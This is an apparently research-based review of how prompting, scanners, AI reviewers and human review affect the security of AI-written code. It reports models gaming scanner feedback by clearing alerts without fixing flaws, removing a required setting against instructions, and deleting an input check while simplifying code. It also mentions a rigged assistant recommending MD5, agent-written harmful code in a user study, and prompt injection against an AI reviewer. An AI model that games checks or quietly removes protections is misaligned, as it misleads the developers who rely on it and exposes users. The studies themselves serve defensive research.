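| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 10 of 20 | 3 | 4.6 | 12 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 9 of 20 | 6 | 3.9 | 10 of 20 |

(The averages leave out one developer in each of the first two groups whose program didn't work. In one passage, the paper gives the final averages of the last two groups as their first ones.)

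Both groups with the security instruction did significantly better at first than both groups without it, although the weakest of these comparisons was only just significant (p = 0.048). Also telling people to use AI did not significantly weaken the effect. The gap between 1.3 and 0.3 means less than it seems to, because it depends on the six people in those two groups who hashed passwords in their first submission.

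Developers were poor judges of whether they needed to be told to store passwords securely. Of the 40 who were told, 31 said they would have done so anyway, but only six of the 40 who were not told hashed the passwords at first.

#### Did the assistants help?

Yardim and colleagues also conclude that AI improved security when developers were told both to use it and to store passwords securely. In that group, the 13 people who used AI averaged 4.6 on their first submission, and the 7 who didn't averaged 0.9. However, developers still decided for themselves whether to use it. The seven had already disregarded the instruction to use AI, so some may have paid little attention to the one about security too, though three of them believed that their unprotected passwords were secure. In the group told only to store passwords securely, where avoiding AI broke no instruction, users averaged 4.2 and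 non-users 3.7. This much smaller gap suggests that most of the difference in the other group came from which developers chose to use AI, not from the AI itself.

A smaller lab study by the same researchers, with 21 computer science students, shows how an assistant can help or hinder someone asked for security. One student didn't know what a salt was but copied a properly salted hash from ChatGPT. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a slow hash function with a built-in salt, to another student, who couldn't get the library to work. The student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible, then used the fast, unsalted hash it suggested instead.

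A third student had no security instruction. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt in the middle of an answer about something else, and the student adopted every suggestion in that answer except bcrypt. The student didn't regard security as part of the task.

### Asking again once the code works

The 41 freelancers whose first submission left passwords readable received a second request, and 35 submitted a new version. The score of the group that started with no instruction rose from 1.3 to 5.2, above the final score of the group told about security from the beginning.

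This might mean that developers attend to security more easily once the program works, but the trial didn't isolate the effect of timing. The second request also alerted developers to a problem in their own code, which the instruction at the start could not do. And it went only to those whose code stored passwords in readable form, so anyone in the security group who had chosen a weak hash was not asked to fix it.

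The request was also vague, and developers interpreted it differently. Seven people in the group told to use AI ended up with an unsalted fast hash, compared with one in the group given no instruction. The six developers who declined to revise had all used Base64, which rewrites data in different characters and which anyone can reverse. They replied that the passwords were already encrypted, encoded or secure. Two others used Base64 in the version they submitted after the request.

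Developers can also ask a model to make code more secure after it has written it. After their trial with professional Java developers, Mousavi and colleagues took 38 saved conversations with GitHub Copilot and added one message to each: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices." The table shows how Copilot then handled the flaws in the code.

| Flaw | Copilot's response |
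|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified encryption protocol | Fixed 13 of 14 |
| Certificate check turned off | Fixed the only case |
| No check on the server's name | Fixed 42%, and gave relevant advice in 45% of the other cases |
| Secret for the Google login stored unprotected | Advice only |
| Access tokens stored unencrypted | Suggested hidden files or restricted permissions, which are inadequate |
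| No random value linking Google's reply to the request | Nothing |
| No proof that the program collecting the token is the one that asked for it | Nothing |
| No authentication of Google's server | Nothing |

Copilot did best where the flaw was a visible setting with a well-known correct value. It did worst on the Google login, where the code lacked whole steps. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that such steps are also missing from much of the public code that models learn from. A model newer than GPT-4o might find more flaws.

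The experiment measured only what the model changed. It did not test whether developers would think to ask for security or would act on advice that came without a fix. One developer in the trial had failed to act on such advice.

Another developer in the trial first told Copilot that it was a security expert. Copilot's first answer still turned off the certificate check, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check the code for security, Copilot restored the check. This is a single case, but it suggests that asking for a review can improve security more than assigning an expert role.

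### How much to spell out

The word "secure" alone gives a model little guidance. *You still have to study* (2024) found that telling assistants to make their code secure often improved it but in many cases was not enough.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, compared requests with four levels of detail about security. They had five combinations of assistant and model build a small website with registration and login pages. The first request didn't mention security. The second added the word "secure", and the third also included a long list of rules from the password and login guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency. In the fourth, the assistant received its earlier code and the list, reported which rules the code met, partly met or missed, and then revised the code to address the gaps.

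Adding the word "secure" produced modest and inconsistent gains. The list produced clear gains, and the self-audit produced the best results. For example, none of the five programs from the basic request locked an account after repeated failed logins, compared with one with the word "secure", four with the list, and all five after the audit. All 20 programs used safe database queries, even when the request didn't mention security.

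The scores partly measure how closely the code followed the list, because Singh and colleagues based their checklist on the same NIST guidelines as the list. The audit also repeated the whole list, so the benefit could have come from the second attempt, the reminder or both. Singh and colleagues call repeated auditing "strictly required", but 20 programs are too few to show that.

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, ran a much larger test with newer models. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description plus a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph listed specific measures, including safe database queries, strong password hashing, protection against cross-site request forgery and secure cookie settings.

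Scanners reported about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and between 13 and 14 with it. The reduction was 35% after adjusting for differences between the applications, and it was similar for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall reduction was in simple configuration problems, such as missing security headers (instructions to the browser to switch on protections). Andročec didn't check whether an attacker could exploit any of the reported problems. The study also didn't test an equally long paragraph about something else, so it can't separate the effect of the security content from that of a longer and more demanding request.

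Other results are less encouraging. Andročec cites one study of five models in which adding security wording to prompts changed the types of weakness but did not significantly reduce their total number. Andročec also notes that a general security reminder on BaxBench helped reasoning models but not others. On SusVibes, even hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

Andročec suggests that a paragraph of security requirements helps most when an agent builds something new, because the requirements can then influence the default settings. SusVibes uses existing projects, where the defaults are already set and the danger lies in the new feature's logic. This explanation fits the results, but the studies also differ in their models, prompt wording and ways of counting flaws, so whether a project is new may not be the main reason the results differ.

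### Extra packages

Andročec's security paragraph had a side effect. The average number of packages that an application listed roughly doubled, from about three to more than six. High-severity published vulnerabilities in those packages rose from 198 to 344. (These counts cover only the JavaScript applications, because the tool for Python packages didn't report severity.)

Some of the new packages had no use in the application. Twenty of the JavaScript descriptions did not mention users, accounts or logins. With the security paragraph, the agents included a package for logins or sessions in 36 of the 38 applications they built from these descriptions, compared with 17 of 38 without it. The agents apparently treated some of the requirements as features to add.

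The additional vulnerabilities came with three packages that compile code on the developer's machine during installation. These vulnerabilities were in the tools that do the compiling, several steps removed from the application's own code. The 67 applications that used at least one of the three packages averaged 5.1 high-severity vulnerabilities in their packages, while the 12 that used only alternatives that don't need these tools had none.

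Andročec therefore recommends naming the libraries in the request as well as the protections. The advice is sensible, although the experiment didn't test it and the agents' choice of library wasn't random. The paragraph's instruction to hash passwords with "bcrypt or Argon2" may have caused part of the problem, because bcrypt is the name of both a method and one of the three packages.

The rise from 198 to 344 probably overstates the added danger. Vulnerabilities per listed package didn't increase, and many published vulnerabilities are in code that the application never uses. But each new package is another outside supplier to trust and another name that a model could get wrong, so a developer who asks for security still has to check what the agent installed.

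### Teaching developers what to ask for

To ask an AI assistant for secure code, someone has to know which protections to request. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, trained 12 Java developers to state in their prompts who may do what, how the program should check input and handle errors, and which security assumptions it makes. Each developer built one part of a user-management system with GPT-5.2 before the training and a different part with the same model afterward.

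Two of the researchers reviewed all the code and confirmed 162 weaknesses before the training and 111 after it. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. Weaknesses in controlling who may see or change which data fell by 53%. Problems with sessions and browser protections hardly changed.

Everyone did the trained round second, and no comparison group did two rounds without training. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice, or from developers realizing that the study was about security. Half of them got the two sets of tasks in the opposite order, which controlled for differences in difficulty but not for these other effects.

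Developers can put a request for secure code in a rules file such as AGENTS.md instead of writing it each time. A guide from OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, offers wording for such files. For Java, it recommends telling the assistant to use a particular password encoder from the Spring framework instead of writing its own hashing code. The guide doesn't measure the effect of its advice.

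Standing instructions should be useful mainly because developers often forget to ask for security, as most did in the Java trial. Andročec's results are the closest evidence that a file of such instructions would work, since every application in the second set received the same paragraph regardless of its purpose. The results also show that an agent may apply general instructions where they aren't needed.

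### Warnings about a bad suggestion

A warning applies to code that the assistant has already written, so it only helps if the developer rejects code that appears to work. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina, 2025) studied this with 76 freelance developers and another password storage task. In three of the four conditions, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had rigged to recommend MD5, an old hash function so fast that a thief can test enormous numbers of password guesses.

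Serafini and colleagues tried security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and published guidelines on storing passwords. These measures made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those warned that the suggestion was insecure still accepted weak code. The researchers report that these developers mistakenly thought the code was secure and were often confident in their choice.

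We can't tell from the 32% how much the notification helped, because that depends on how many would have accepted the code without it. If 90% would have, the notification prevented most of the harm, but if only 35% would have, it made almost no difference. Either way, 32% is too many for a warning to be the only protection for something as important as passwords.

*Coding With "Enemy"* (Ye et al., 2026) found that 94% of more than 100 developers missed harmful code from an agent. When developers had a monitoring tool, 56% accepted the code despite warnings.

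In the two password studies, the developers who kept MD5 thought it was secure, and most of those who refused to replace Base64 thought Base64 was secure. Telling them to store passwords securely, or that a suggestion may be insecure, doesn't correct the false belief. A better warning would probably name the flaw, explain what an attacker could do and offer a working replacement. For Base64, it might say that anyone with the database can turn the stored text back into passwords, and then show the bcrypt version. The replacement matters because developers may give up on a safe option that is hard to install, as the student with the bcrypt library did.

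Frequent warnings about harmless suggestions may also teach developers to dismiss them, as frequent permission prompts seemed to do in Anthropic's study.

### Choosing the wording and the moment

The best evidence is for telling developers explicitly that security is part of the task. Yardim and colleagues assigned that instruction at random, and it had a large effect. However, their study tested it on one familiar problem with a standard solution. In the Java trial, a similar instruction did not lead anyone to add the less familiar check on the server's name.

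Detailed requests seem to work better on the model than emphatic ones. In the Java example, Copilot added the missing check less than half the time when asked to follow best practices. "Make sure the name in the certificate matches the server" would identify the step directly, though nobody tested that wording. A developer who can write that sentence already knows about the flaw, so the people who most need a detailed request are the least able to write one. A team can get around this by having someone with security knowledge write a list for the kind of software it builds, leaving out protections that don't apply and naming approved packages.

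No study isolated the effect of timing, but there are good reasons to ask for security both before and after the assistant writes the code. A request at the start can influence decisions that are tedious to change later, such as which library handles logins. A second request, once the program works, can catch some of what the first one missed. Only the earlier request can prevent harm from installing software or running a command. A model's review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe, since Copilot did not mention three of the flaws in the Google login.

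## Automatic scanners and AI code reviewers

Scanners and AI reviewers check code whether or not anyone asked for secure code. They catch some flaws that developers miss, but an alert often doesn't lead to a fix. When GitHub projects turned on code scanning, one common kind of flaw fell by about 2%. In one experiment, giving a scanner's findings to a capable model for repair produced more secure programs but also more broken ones.

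### How a static analyser traces untrusted input

The simplest static analysers look for risky patterns. Bandit, a free tool for Python, turns a program into a tree of its parts and flags calls known to be dangerous. More advanced analysers, such as GitHub's CodeQL, also follow data from one part of the program to another. Here, a web page looks up a customer's orders:

```python
def search_page():
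    name = request.args["name"]
    return find_orders(name)

def find_orders(customer):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'")
```

The analyser has a list of sources, where outside data enters the program, and a list of sinks, operations that are dangerous if an attacker controls their input. In this code, `request.args` is a source and `db.execute` is a sink. The analyser marks `name` as untrusted and follows it into the second function, where it becomes `customer`. It also marks the command built from `customer` as untrusted. When that command reaches the sink, the analyser reports the whole path as a possible SQL injection. It would report nothing if the value had passed through a function listed as making it safe, or if the code had sent the name separately from the command.

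Mistakes in the lists cause both false alarms and missed flaws. If nobody has listed a company's own function for cleaning input, the analyser flags safe code. It may also miss a real flaw if the unlisted function is one that runs database commands.

Some flaws involve no such path. Even with a safe query, this page shows a customer's orders to anyone who types that customer's name, because the code never checks who is asking. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), pattern-based rules can't detect missing permission checks, errors in business logic or flaws that depend on the running system.

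### How an AI reviewer reads a change

An AI reviewer is a language model that receives a proposed change and returns comments, sometimes with a verdict. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PRGuard. First, an ordinary program collects code connected to the change, such as the functions that call it and similar pages elsewhere in the project. The model then describes what the change does and lists possible vulnerabilities. In a separate step, it checks each one against the project's code. A fixed rule then blocks the change if the evidence supports a vulnerability, leaves a comment if the evidence is incomplete, and otherwise approves the change.

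An AI reviewer could notice that a new page doesn't check who owns an order when every other page does, but only if it receives the code for those other pages. It also can't check the code against a rule that nobody wrote down. The code under review can contain misleading comments or planted instructions, and PRGuard's developers list prompt injection as a remaining risk.

### Precision and recall

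Recall is the share of flawed changes that a checker flags. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are actually flawed:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flawed and flagged}}{\text{all flawed}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{flawed and flagged}}{\text{all flagged}}$$

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 40 of which have a security flaw, and a scanner flags 60% of the flawed changes and 10% of the rest.

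| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 864 | 880 |

Recall is 60% and precision is 20%, so four out of five alerts are false. If developers investigate every alert and repair every real flaw, 16 of the 40 flawed changes remain. If they grow tired of false alarms and investigate only a quarter of the alerts, about 34 remain.

Precision depends on how common flaws are. If half of the 1,000 changes were flawed, the same scanner would flag 300 flawed changes and 50 sound ones, for a precision of 86%. A benchmark full of vulnerable code can therefore make a scanner look much more precise than it would be in everyday use.

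Comparing precision with the overall share of flawed code shows how much a flag raises the likelihood of a flaw. In the example, a flagged change is five times as likely as an average one to be flawed. Lunghi and colleagues ran Bandit and Semgrep, another pattern-based scanner, on AI-written Python and found no such increase. Among the working BaxBench applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of those flagged and 41.0% overall, so the alerts gave no information about which applications an attacker could exploit.

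Recall varied widely between benchmarks. The scanners flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications in that set. On SecEvalPlus, a set of tasks built around serious weaknesses, they flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. On RiskyPy, they flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but that benchmark was built from tasks that tend to trigger these scanners.

A scanner that follows data through a program, such as CodeQL, might do better. However, *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a separate test in which CodeQL flagged none of 90 AI-written C and Python programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable.

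### Alerts, automatic updates and code scanning on GitHub

The best field evidence predates coding agents. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* (Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags, 2023) studied the histories of 51,097 repositories before and after three security measures. GitHub had not assigned the measures at random, so the study used related activity, such as updates to packages with no known flaws, to predict what would have happened without them.

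| Measure | What it did | Outcome counted | Predicted without it | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts (2017) | Warned about packages with known vulnerabilities | Updates to a safe version | 1,126 | 2,806 (+149%) |
| Automatic updates (2019) | Opened a pull request with the safe version | Updates to a safe version, per month | 105 | 138 (+32%) |
| Code scanning (2020) | Ran CodeQL on the project's own code | Cross-site scripting flaws per repository | 1.85 | 1.81 (−2%) |

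The percentages are not directly comparable because the first two are increases in the number of repairs, from a low starting point, while the third is a reduction in the flaws that remain. The estimates for packages are also imprecise. The range is 55% to 243% for alerts and −34% to 97% for automatic updates. The range for automatic updates includes zero effect, even though the paper gives a p-value of 0.001.

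Detecting flaws in a project's own code rarely led to repairs. Among repositories where CodeQL found vulnerabilities, about 16% ended with fewer, 68% showed no improvement and 16% ended with more. Most of the increases don't show that scanning did harm, because developers kept adding code. Two projects added 24 and 127 flaws on purpose to test the scanner. In Python code, poor input checking did not change significantly.

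Alerts also seem to have made developers slightly less likely to add vulnerable packages, with 264 additions a month instead of the predicted 304. Developers did not reverse updates more often than before, so the updates probably didn't break many programs.

Fischer and colleagues attribute much of the difference to design. GitHub sent package alerts by email and named the safe version, and developers could apply an automatic update with one click. Scanning results were behind a small icon and several menus and came without a ready-made fix. This explanation is plausible, but rewriting code is also harder than changing a version number. Ayala and Garcia (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories*, found scanning enabled in only 13.5% of the popular repositories that could use it.

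CodeQL both produced the warnings and counted the flaws, so the 2% covers only flaws that CodeQL can detect.

### Returning findings to the model

A coding assistant can now attempt the repairs that developers skipped. Lunghi and colleagues tested this with two older Qwen2.5 models and the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. In one method, Semgrep checked the code after each new line. If it raised an alert, a program deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the finding and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. In another method, Bandit checked the finished program and the model tried to repair it, for up to five rounds. For comparison, they also had models criticise and revise their own code without a scanner.

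The table shows DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favourable to scanners. The last column compares the amount of text the model generated.

| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Works and has no alerts | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Scanner feedback while writing | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| Repair of the finished program | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
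| Self-criticism, no scanner | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Scanner feedback during code writing reduced the share of programs that worked but were insecure from 43.8% to 17.8%, a drop of 26 percentage points. Only about 12 of those points came from an increase in secure, working programs, while the other 14 came from a decrease in working programs. Self-criticism without a scanner did almost as well on security, but at a much higher cost.

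A language model judged which RiskyPy programs were secure. Security is hard to judge even for people, and two experienced engineers who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33 of them.

Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method on any of the three benchmarks. The researchers also followed each case in which a scanner rule interrupted a model as it wrote code. For DeepSeek, 64 of 354 cases ended with a working program that was newly secure, and 32 with a program that no longer worked. For the larger Qwen model, the figures were 15 and 51 of 320. Models did best when the repair was a simple substitution, such as a safer library for reading XML files. They often broke the program when they had to reorganise the code around the flaw. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which repeated repairs help when the report gives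 a precise location but can cause new faults when it is vague.

Models also act on false alarms that a developer would probably dismiss. BaxBench applications must accept connections from outside their container, and a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek, the share of applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, largely because the attacks could no longer reach them. The share that both worked and resisted attack also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

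### Removing the alert without removing the flaw

A developer who used Semgrep and Bandit alerts to judge the feedback would greatly overestimate how well it worked. On RiskyPy, the feedback raised the share of working DeepSeek programs with no alerts by 47 percentage points, but the share that were secure by only 12. Across four scanner-based methods and three models, all 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement when measured by the scanners, but only 2 did when security was measured independently.

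*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a much broader comparison, found the same thing. It reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, then tested ten techniques on four models with equal numbers of model calls. The baseline generated several programs and kept the one that ranked best, using a static analyser as part of the ranking. Sending the analyser's findings back for repair beat this baseline only on the number of issues the analyser itself reported. A scanner may therefore be more useful for choosing between several attempts than for guiding repairs to one.

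A scanner can also miss the removal of a protection. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had models revise small programs ten times. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that checked users' input. The database queries were still in the safe form, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a problem.

The researchers then made Semgrep a compulsory check that rejected any revision with new vulnerabilities. By Semgrep's count, the share of programs that ended up less secure necessarily fell from 11.5% to zero. But a separate AI reviewer found that hidden security problems increased in 20.8% of cases, compared with 12.5% without the check. The paper suggests that passing the scan led the model to make riskier changes.

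That explanation is doubtful. The percentages correspond to 20 and 12 of 96 programs, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A check that only ran tests had an even higher rate of hidden problems (22.9%), and combining the tests with Semgrep brought the rate back to 12.5%. The result does show that security can worsen even when a scan comes back clean, but it doesn't establish that scanning causes the decline.

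### What AI reviewers find

Early results for AI reviewers were poor. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities. The feature often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and commented mostly on style and spelling.

Newer reviewers do better, but they can block a vulnerable change for the wrong reason. The PRGuard paper tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 pull requests that each contained a known vulnerability. It blocked 24 of them but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. In one pull request, a user could gain access to someone else's project by supplying its identifier. A reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how a page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed that problem and tried again might have merged the access flaw.

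CodeRabbit struggled most when a pull request lacked a necessary check. It blocked 9 of these 14 pull requests but identified the missing check in only 3. It also found none of the 7 vulnerabilities that required evidence from files outside the change. CodeQL had rules relevant to 21 of the 31 pull requests but found none of the known vulnerabilities.

The version of PRGuard that used a DeepSeek model identified 22 of the 31 vulnerabilities, and CodeRabbit identified 16. PRGuard's lead came entirely from 12 vulnerabilities that another version of PRGuard had discovered. On the other 19, each reviewer identified 12. PRGuard also wrongly blocked 4 or 5 of 50 sound changes, depending on the model. CodeRabbit wrongly blocked none, but it reviewed only six.

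These tests measure detection and do not show whether a developer would have made the repair. Field data suggest that developers ignore most automated comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human reviewers' comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from automated reviewers. In the paper's own sample of public projects, developers merged 45.2% of pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on.

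Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame noisy comments for the lower merge rate. In 59 of 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated comments, fewer than about a third of the comments concerned a substantial problem. But they didn't analyse the comments on merged pull requests in the same way, so they can't show that noise made the difference. Lack of interest in a pull request could also explain both why no person reviewed it and why it wasn't merged. A lower merge rate isn't necessarily bad for security, since some of the rejected changes may have been flawed.

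### Reviewers that share the writer's model

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may fail in the same way twice. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument using a basic result about combining imperfect judges. For two reviewers,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

Two reviews that each miss 40% of flaws will together miss 16% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% if they always miss the same flaws.

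Models can recognise many of their own mistakes when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default*, models reviewed programs that they had written and the solver had proved vulnerable, and flagged 70 of 89. This measures only recall, so a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would score 100%. But it rules out the strongest version of the argument, that a model can't detect any flaw it would write itself.

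*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the claim more directly, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors in all. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, a statistically significant improvement. When the same model did both reviews, 52% of the errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% when the models differed.

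This is only modest support for the idea of shared blind spots. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement could have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. On code alone, Claude's reviews scored higher than those of the other models. Also, most of the planted errors were not security flaws.

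The data have problems too. Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining Claude records contain no original model output.

Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee independence. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors.

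### Blocking a change or leaving a comment

A scanner or reviewer can block a merge or just leave a comment. Developers can't simply overlook a block, but a mistaken block disrupts work more than an unnecessary comment does. In the example with 1,000 changes, blocking every flagged change would stop 96 sound changes along with the 24 flawed ones.

Companies can reduce this burden by blocking only the most serious findings. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) describes an organisation that began with nightly scans and, after a few months, added a check that could reject merges. *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (2026) reports that the check rejected any change with more than one flaw in the "blocker" category, the most serious, or more than two in the "critical" category. A change with a single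 blocker flaw could therefore still pass.

No published study seems to have randomly assigned developers to a blocking check or an advisory comment with the same findings and compared the security of their code. The GitHub study can't show which works better, because none of its three measures blocked anything. In the monitoring-tool experiment, more than half of the developers who had the tool accepted harmful code despite its warnings. A block would have stopped them, but the experiment didn't test one.

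*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* offers the closest comparison, though it tested models instead of people. In one version of the system, the model's instructions listed which protections to preserve, but the system accepted every revision. By Semgrep's count, security worsened in 2.5% of cases. Another version gave no such guidance but rejected revisions that failed its checks, and security never worsened by the same count. However, it rejected 42% of attempts and completed only 72% of the requested revisions, while the version with guidance alone completed all of them. The two versions also differed in what they checked, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting revisions.

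## Human review of AI-written changes

A person usually decides whether to merge a change, whatever security scanners report. Reviewers miss many security flaws, often because they are looking for something else. In one experiment, reviewers found 12% of the planted flaws without special instructions and 54% when asked to look for security problems. The code was human-written, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI-written code.

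### What a second person can add

A human reviewer may know things the agent was never told, such as which data is private or that the project already has a function for checking permissions. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) looked for signs of this knowledge in 92,042 comments on agent-written pull requests. At least 6.5% of the comments named an existing part of the project outside the change, and the true share is probably higher because the method misses many such references. The two engineers at Bashi AI also told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it.

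However, most reviewing isn't about security. Farrag cites research showing that most defects reviewers find affect how easy the code is to understand and change, not what it does.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and colleagues had 146 people review a code change that contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws. Of the 80 people whose code was open to SQL injection, 52 (65%) noticed the flaw. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to check a quantity supplied by the user. Only 14 of them (21%) found that flaw, although 37 found the ordinary bug.

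The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and let them look again. This time 13 of 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of 52 found the missing check. But reviewers at work don't usually know that the code is vulnerable, and a second look might have helped even without the warning.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a more realistic request and included a comparison group. They had 150 people review 160 lines of Java for registering users. The code wrote passwords into an error log and used MD5, the weak hash function from the password studies. The comparison group had no special instructions. The researchers mentioned their interest in security issues to the other three groups, and gave two of those groups a checklist as well.

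| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The instructed reviewers found a little over four times the share of flaws that the other reviewers found. The paper describes them as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

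Neither checklist added a significant benefit, even though the short one covered only matters relevant to this code. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But participants' explanations suggest why a checklist might not help much. Those without security instructions often said they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure of the code, and three said that finding the weak hash function, MD5, wasn't their job. Most of those who were asked to look for security issues and still missed MD5 blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, and a checklist question about weak algorithms doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak.

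The experiment tested one request in one review. A standard reminder on every pull request might lose its effect, as permission prompts seem to.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how people review code they believe is AI-written. It tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written Python, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements gave no sign of a more thorough review. An "AI-generated" label may therefore make reviewers spend more time without making them look for the right things, though the study didn't measure whether they found the faults.

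If reviewers miss flaws mainly because they aren't thinking about security, asking them to look for security flaws should also work on AI-written code. This is a reasonable guess, and asking takes almost no effort.

### Security smells in agent-written pull requests

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 pull requests, with 16,112 file changes, from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. They used two language models to search for security smells (signs of a possible weakness), but only in lines added to files where mistakes are especially risky, such as build settings and scripts.

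They found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests. Most of the smells (82.3%) concerned outside software that the project uses. For example, a build file might fetch whatever version of a tool has a certain label, and the tool's owner can later move that label to different code. An attacker who took over the owner's account could then change what the project runs without editing the project's files. This weakness does no harm unless someone tampers with the tool, so 38.9% is not the share of pull requests that an attacker could exploit.

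Nearly all the smells rated critical were credentials, such as passwords or access keys, written into the code. The models flagged 294 of these. The researchers labelled 272 of those and judged 74 (27%) to be genuine. People had introduced 50 of the 74 and agents the other 24, so a reviewer who checks only the agent's part of a pull request would miss most of them.

It is less clear how many of the genuine secrets review caught. The paper's abstract states that human and automated review missed 81.1% of them (60 of 74) before the code was integrated. But a chart on Sakib and colleagues' poster labels the same 60 as "silently removed". If someone deleted a key before the merge without leaving a comment, review may have caught it. The chart attributes all 14 reported secrets to automated tools, so there is no sign that a human reviewer reported any. Even a secret removed before the merge needs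 replacing, because anyone could have copied it from the public pull request.

#### Using language models as the judge

To check the models, the researchers compared their answers with human labels on 376 file changes. The models' precision was 90.8% and their recall was 77.5%. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, then

$$\text{real number} \approx \text{number flagged} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \text{number flagged} \times \frac{0.908}{0.775} \approx 1.17 \times \text{number flagged}$$

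The models' mistakes would therefore make the number of affected file changes too low by about a seventh.

However, an average over all smells is a poor measure of performance on the rare and serious ones. A model can correctly label a placeholder password in a test file as a hard-coded credential even though it poses no danger. This is probably why precision was high overall while only 27% of the labelled secrets were genuine. The models also received only added lines, so they couldn't detect when a change had deleted a protection.

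### How quickly people merge agents' work

In AIDev's selection of popular projects, 57.7% of the merged agent-written pull requests were merged within six minutes, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). The merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that the median time to a decision was less than an hour for OpenAI Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot.

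Six minutes is too short for a careful review of a large change. But some developers may have read the code in the agent's window before opening the pull request, and that reading would leave no record on GitHub.

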